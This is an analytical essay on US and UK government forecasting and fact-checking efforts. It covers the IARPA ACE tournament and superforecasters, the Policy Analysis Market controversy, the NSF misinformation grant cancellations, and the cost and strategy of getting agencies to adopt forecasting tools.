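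*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains the rules of IARPA's tournament. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, more than 200 in the first two years, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. Each team recruited its own forecasters and could train them and combine their answers however it liked. IARPA compared the teams' Brier scores over the whole time each question was open, so teams scored better if they were right early.

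The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, which used the tournament to run experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project began with 2,246 people and randomly assigned them to groups. Some worked alone, some could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some discussed the questions in online teams of up to 25, and others traded on a prediction market. Some participants also took a 45-minute course that taught them to check how often similar events had happened before and to watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, the top 2%, into five elite teams.

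The table shows average scores in that second year, grouped by when people made the forecast. This tournament's scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and a 50% guess on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
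| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. The questions in the table were open for at least a month, so an official could have had equally good forecasts weeks sooner. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, which could distort these averages, but superforecasters were still far ahead after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this. They also did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had just been lucky.

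The project's best method beat the simple average of its untrained individuals by 60% and the other teams by 40%, according to Tetlock and colleagues. They credit recruitment, training and teamwork or markets with gains of about 10% each. The largest gain, about 35%, came from the statistics used to combine the forecasts. In its simplest form, the method takes the group's average probability *p* and replaces it with

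*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

where *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. This makes sense when each forecaster knows something different. Each may have only enough evidence for 70%, but the evidence they hold between them justifies more. If they have all read the same newspaper article, the adjustment just makes the group overconfident.

Paying the forecasters cost little. The project gave people who answered enough questions $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, plus $100 for coming back. Even if everyone who started had qualified, these payments would have totaled about $890,000 over two years, although the researchers who ran the experiments must have cost far more.

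### Did they beat the professionals?

The common claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret material goes beyond the evidence. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* traces it to a comparison between the Good Judgment Project and the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where officials traded points on a classified network. The project's best method scored about 0.15, roughly a third lower than the market's score of about 0.23 (lower scores are more accurate).

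However, the two sides combined their forecasts in different ways, and the officials' market seems to have had little trading. When the project's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the officials. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* adds that the comparison covered all the project's survey forecasters, not just the superforecasters. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to combine forecasts than about whether talented amateurs know more than analysts.

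Another study found the officials' market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Such reports mostly use words rather than numbers, so five analysts estimated the probability each one implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputes the finding because the five had already made their own forecasts on the same questions, and their readings of the reports might reflect their own opinions. The best-supported result from ACE is therefore that training, teams and better averaging improve forecasts, which it tested by random assignment.

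### Two citations a year

Even that result changed little in the agencies that paid for it. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew ACE or the officials' market. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people between 2010 and 2020. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited it 10 to 20 times in all, or at most one citation per 9,500 forecasts. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to include forecasts from ACE's methods in a finished report.

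No agency took on the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments that draw on all the intelligence agencies, ran it temporarily, then gave it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a working service was outside their job, which is to research new methods. The market's funding expired in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' explanations into five kinds. Fifteen of the 25 mentioned bureaucratic politics, 14 a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 12 ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two said the tools were hard to use, and only two said the methods were hard to understand.

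The bureaucratic problems were partly about status. A prediction market gives a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's, and it leaves a record of who was wrong. There was also no office responsible for spreading new methods across the agencies. As one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." On the lack of interest, another complained that the designers had tried to make analysis more accurate instead of more useful. As for ignorance, one analyst had assumed that the forecasters were bored colleagues without a real job.

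These are opinions about why something failed, mostly from people with some connection to forecasting, and Samotin and colleagues counted an answer under a heading if any of the three thought it fitted. But the account matches Siegel's experience of selling to companies, and the market's history supports it, since two organisations had the chance to run an accurate system and neither wanted to.

### Adding machines

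In its next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA tried to make forecasts more accurate still by combining human forecasters with statistical models. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, describe the programme's main trial, which ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions. Their system had 547 paid participants. Some saw charts of past data, and others also saw a model's prediction, which they could accept or ignore. A control group of 538 people used a separate website without charts or models.

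The best hybrid method was about 10% more accurate than the best control method, with a Brier score of 0.3065 compared with 0.3398. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* lists this gain first among the programme's accomplishments.

The models may account for little of the gain. The winning method pooled the forecasts of both groups, so it drew on twice as many people as the control. Benjamin and colleagues found that a better way of averaging the control group's own forecasts would have produced 31% of the gain. Adding the other group's forecasts brought this to 97%, and adding the models' predictions supplied the last 3%. The models might also have helped the people who saw them, but only the most skilled forecasters seemed to benefit, and the typical participant in those groups was no more accurate than the typical member of the control group.

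The models were simple by today's standards, and sometimes had to produce a forecast within hours of receiving a new kind of question. Current AI systems would contribute much more. IARPA's choice of programme matters more here than the result. It already had a method that worked and that nobody used, and it spent nearly three more years trying to improve accuracy. Research agencies tend to do this because they can improve accuracy without anyone else's cooperation. The programme ended in May 2020, the same year the officials' market ended.

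### The market that Congress killed

Worse things can happen to such a project than being ignored. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing to open the Policy Analysis Market, which the economist Robin Hanson helped to design. People would have traded contracts on the political stability, economic growth, military activity and other measures of eight Middle Eastern countries. They could also have bet on combinations of these measures, so that prices might show how a change in American policy would affect a country's stability.

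On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the Pentagon's planned market as government-run betting on terrorism. The project's website had given the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example of something people might trade on. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before it had opened. John Poindexter, who headed the responsible office, resigned within weeks.

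The senators objected that it was wrong to profit from killings, and that terrorists might make money from their own attacks or trade to mislead the government. The worry about terrorists making money was weak, because Hanson expected traders to stake only tens of dollars, and anyone planning an attack could earn far more by betting against airline shares. Misleading trades were a more serious risk, although better-informed traders could have profited by correcting the price. The best objection was that an official American price on a foreign leader's death would insult that leader's government, however accurate the price was.

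Another problem was that few politicians wanted to defend anything Poindexter ran. He had been convicted over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret sale of arms in the 1980s, though a court overturned the convictions. His office was also responsible for Total Information Awareness, a plan to search personal data for signs of terrorism, which had already alarmed Congress.

ACE later asked the public about questions almost as grim, including military clashes and the fall of governments, without a comparable scandal. It paid volunteers for taking part and did not let them bet money. The officials' market used points instead of dollars and ran on a classified network. These changes removed the gambling and the public price on a killing, which had made the earlier project so easy to attack. But secrecy also limits how many people will defend a market's budget, because few can see the market.

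### The grants that ended in 2025

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government funder of research, faced a longer dispute. In 2021 it began a programme on trust in online information. Twelve teams got up to $750,000 each to develop tools, and six of them later got up to $5 million each. Several of the tools were meant to help journalists, communities or social networks find and answer false claims.

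In February 2024 a Republican-led subcommittee of the House of Representatives accused the NSF of paying for automated censorship. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he signed an order against federal involvement in censorship. On 18 April the NSF announced that it was ending grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including research on misinformation and work on diversity. It said it would not support efforts against misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. Within days it ended hundreds of grants on both subjects.

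The critics had a serious case. The US constitution bars the government from suppressing lawful speech, and that protection would mean little if officials could pay others to build systems for suppressing it. Some of the tools were for the staff who decide what a social network removes. The subcommittee published notes in which one team offered to relieve the companies of difficult decisions about censorship.

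The critics could also show that authorities had been too confident about what was false. Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, and stopped in May 2021 when more experts and officials began to take a laboratory origin seriously. A government-funded AI fact-checker built on the official view of 2020 would have made the same mistake on a much larger scale.

But the argument does not cover everything the NSF stopped. Studying how rumours spread does not remove anyone's posts, and neither does a tool that shows readers where a claim came from. People whose posts had been removed sued the government, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they had not shown that officials were responsible, so it did not decide whether officials had gone too far. A government that ends research because of its subject also decides what the public may learn. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered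 the NSF and other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California while a lawsuit continued, so some of the work could resume.

Neither dispute was mainly about whether the tools worked. More accurate forecasts wouldn't have saved the Policy Analysis Market, and a more accurate fact-checker might have frightened the NSF's critics more. Any tool for judging truth will eventually show that some powerful people are wrong, and these may include the people who run government agencies. Attacks can come from either party, and each party led one of these two.

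A tool's design can reduce the danger. Forecasting is safer than fact-checking because both sides can agree on the question before anyone knows which side the outcome will embarrass. A tool that traces a claim to its source is safer than one that labels the claim false. A government that wants to support fact-checking could fund the method and leave the verdicts to independent groups, including some that its critics trust. It should also keep the tool out of any decision to remove posts.

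Public money is still risky. If a change of leadership has a 15% chance of ending a grant each year, a four-year project has a 52% chance of being funded to the end (0.85⁴). A builder who takes such a grant needs enough money from elsewhere to keep the data and the most important staff if the grant is cut.

### What governments pay for now

The RAND Forecasting Initiative is the closest thing the United States has to a successor to ACE. It grew out of Foretell, a public platform that a Georgetown University research centre opened in 2020. The platform later moved, as INFER, to the University of Maryland laboratory that Open Philanthropy funded, and then to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The initiative does not give grants to people who want to build tools.

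The initiative has also held a tournament for RAND staff, and RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* interviews two who did well in it. Both said that structured forecasting, which breaks a complex problem into parts and estimates each one, can make RAND's policy analysis more rigorous. One had not yet used the initiative's forecasts in a project, though he had applied similar methods to studies of past events. The other saw little practical value in questions about very unlikely events. He preferred questions like how many drones Americans will register, because an official can follow the answer from month to month. The interviews suggest that some analysts find forecasting a useful discipline, but they aren't evidence that any agency has acted on a forecast.

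The British government runs its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. The Cabinet Office opened it in 2020, and in about a year some 1,300 people from 41 parts of government and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. Samotin and colleagues suggest studying it, because a different design might have led to more use. The number of forecasts shows that officials are willing to make them, but no such study seems to be public, so it is unclear whether anyone reads them. Like RAND's initiative, Cosmic Bazaar could be a customer for an outside builder, but it doesn't offer grants.

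Britain's research funders have more money, but they give it for other purposes. The largest relevant scheme, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, supports research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. In the first round, 60 of more than 800 applicants succeeded, or about 7%. The institute planned to open another round in summer 2026.

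One of the 60 grants, to LawZero, is close to this subject. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system that tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. This is meant to make the AI safer, but a fact-checker would need the same ability. Someone with an honesty test could apply in a later round by presenting the test as a way to detect AI systems that mislead their users. A platform for human forecasters would probably not fit the grant program.

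The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to back ambitious research, supports the Alignment Project. ARIA's best-known AI programme, Safeguarded AI, is also about the safety of AI systems rather than how people reason.

The work of the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how to do and fund science better, is closer to this subject. With Canadian and American partners, it supports 29 early-career researchers who study how AI is changing science. Six of these fellowships cost $1.5 million, or $250,000 each, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Metascience & AI Postdoctoral Fellowships*. One fellow is examining whether AI's judgements of scientific work can be trusted, which could help a funder decide what to test. But the fellowships don't pay anyone to build or run a tool.

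These British research schemes fund an epistemic tool only if the applicant shows that it serves AI safety or the study of science.

### What it costs to win an agency

A builder who wants a government to use a tool, rather than just fund research on it, has to sell it to an agency. Siegel, who has tried this, describes it as extremely slow and expensive. A company first needs meetings with people who control budgets. To get those meetings, it has to hire former senior officials who can make introductions, and their connections put them in great demand in Washington.

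If the agency agrees, procurement and contracting take months more and can fail for reasons unrelated to the tool. Agencies often buy through a "contract vehicle", an existing agreement that lets them order certain services from certain suppliers without a new competition. A small forecasting company may not be on any agreement that the interested office can use, which leaves an official who wants its forecasts with no practical way to pay for them.

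Suppose a team costs $70,000 a month and spends nine months on meetings and paperwork. It will spend $630,000 before anyone in the agency sees a forecast. If one attempt in three leads to a contract, each contract costs $1.89 million to win. That is almost twice the most that Coefficient Giving expected to pay for a typical project in its last funding call.

Siegel makes this point to defend earlier grants. He thinks $8 million stops sounding like a lot once one works out what it takes to build forecasting into a federal agency's routine. His company took part in some of the philanthropically funded projects, so he has an interest in this view. High costs can also count against a grant. If it takes $8 million to get one agency to use forecasts, they have to improve some very important decisions to justify the expense.

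It is cheaper to work through an organisation that already has the contracts. RAND runs research centres that federal agencies can commission under long-term agreements, and the Maryland laboratory has a similar relationship with the Defense Department. These relationships may be the most valuable thing either organisation brought to INFER. The builder gives up some control and probably part of the money, but avoids most of the nine months.

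### Which route to try

Research agencies like IARPA are the best source of money for a method that doesn't work yet, because they can wait years for a result and run experiments that no customer would pay for. They are weak at handing a method over when the research ends, as the officials' market showed. This is best dealt with before the research starts, when an agency that wants the money can still be asked to name the office that will take over the method and the budget that will pay for it.

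A paying customer inside an agency is harder to find but more valuable. Several people interviewed by Samotin and colleagues said that a tool needs a senior champion, and one added that "someone who controls money is always good." A paying customer also has to decide each year whether the tool is still worth paying for. But the tool then depends on one official, who may change jobs. The champion may help most by making the forecast part of a regular document, because the next official would then have to decide to remove it. One interviewee thought that including a few crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary for the president, would make other offices much more eager to have theirs included.

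The champion will also have to decide who can see the system. Of 18 interviewees with an opinion, nine wanted future platforms to be unclassified, six wanted both kinds, and three wanted only classified ones. An unclassified platform can include allies and outside experts, and all the interviewees liked the idea of including allies. Philanthropies can also support an unclassified platform more easily, since outsiders can see what it produces.

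Legislation would outlast the support of any one champion. One interviewee believed that agencies produce only what the law requires. Sixty percent of the interviewees liked the idea of requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Such a rule might not need an act of Congress, because the Director of National Intelligence already sets standards for analysis, including a duty to consider alternative explanations.

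Others feared that analysts would resent the rule or treat it as a formality. That is likely if it covers every report. A narrower rule, for perhaps 20 important questions a year, would take little of anyone's time. It would also leave a written record of when analysts disagreed with the crowd and who was right, which is the evidence funders have lacked since ACE. The danger is that a law draws attention. Requiring analysts to consult forecasts of oil prices would upset few people, but requiring them to consult an AI fact-checker would restart the dispute over the NSF's grants.

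Philanthropy can pay for a first trial when an official is curious but has no budget. US agencies generally need legal authority to accept gifts, so the money usually has to go to an outside group that does the work. Under a federal scheme, universities and some nonprofits can also lend staff to an agency for up to two years at a time, and can keep paying their salaries.

Trials are valuable mainly because most agencies won't use the tool. Suppose one agency in five would use a forecasting service, and a full service costs $3 million to set up. A philanthropy that chose agencies blindly would spend, on average, $15 million for each service that got used. If it first ran a $300,000 trial at each agency, and the trials always identified the agency that would use the service, it would spend $1.5 million on five trials and $3 million on the service, or $4.5 million in total.

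Real trials will be less reliable, because officials are often enthusiastic about something free. If one unsuitable agency passed its trial for every suitable one, the cost would rise to $7.5 million, still half the cost of choosing blindly. The philanthropy could screen out some agencies that are only being polite by asking each one to pay a small part of the cost from the start. Even a $30,000 payment would require someone to find a contract vehicle and justify the expense to a superior. An office that can't do that for a trial is unlikely to do it for the full service.
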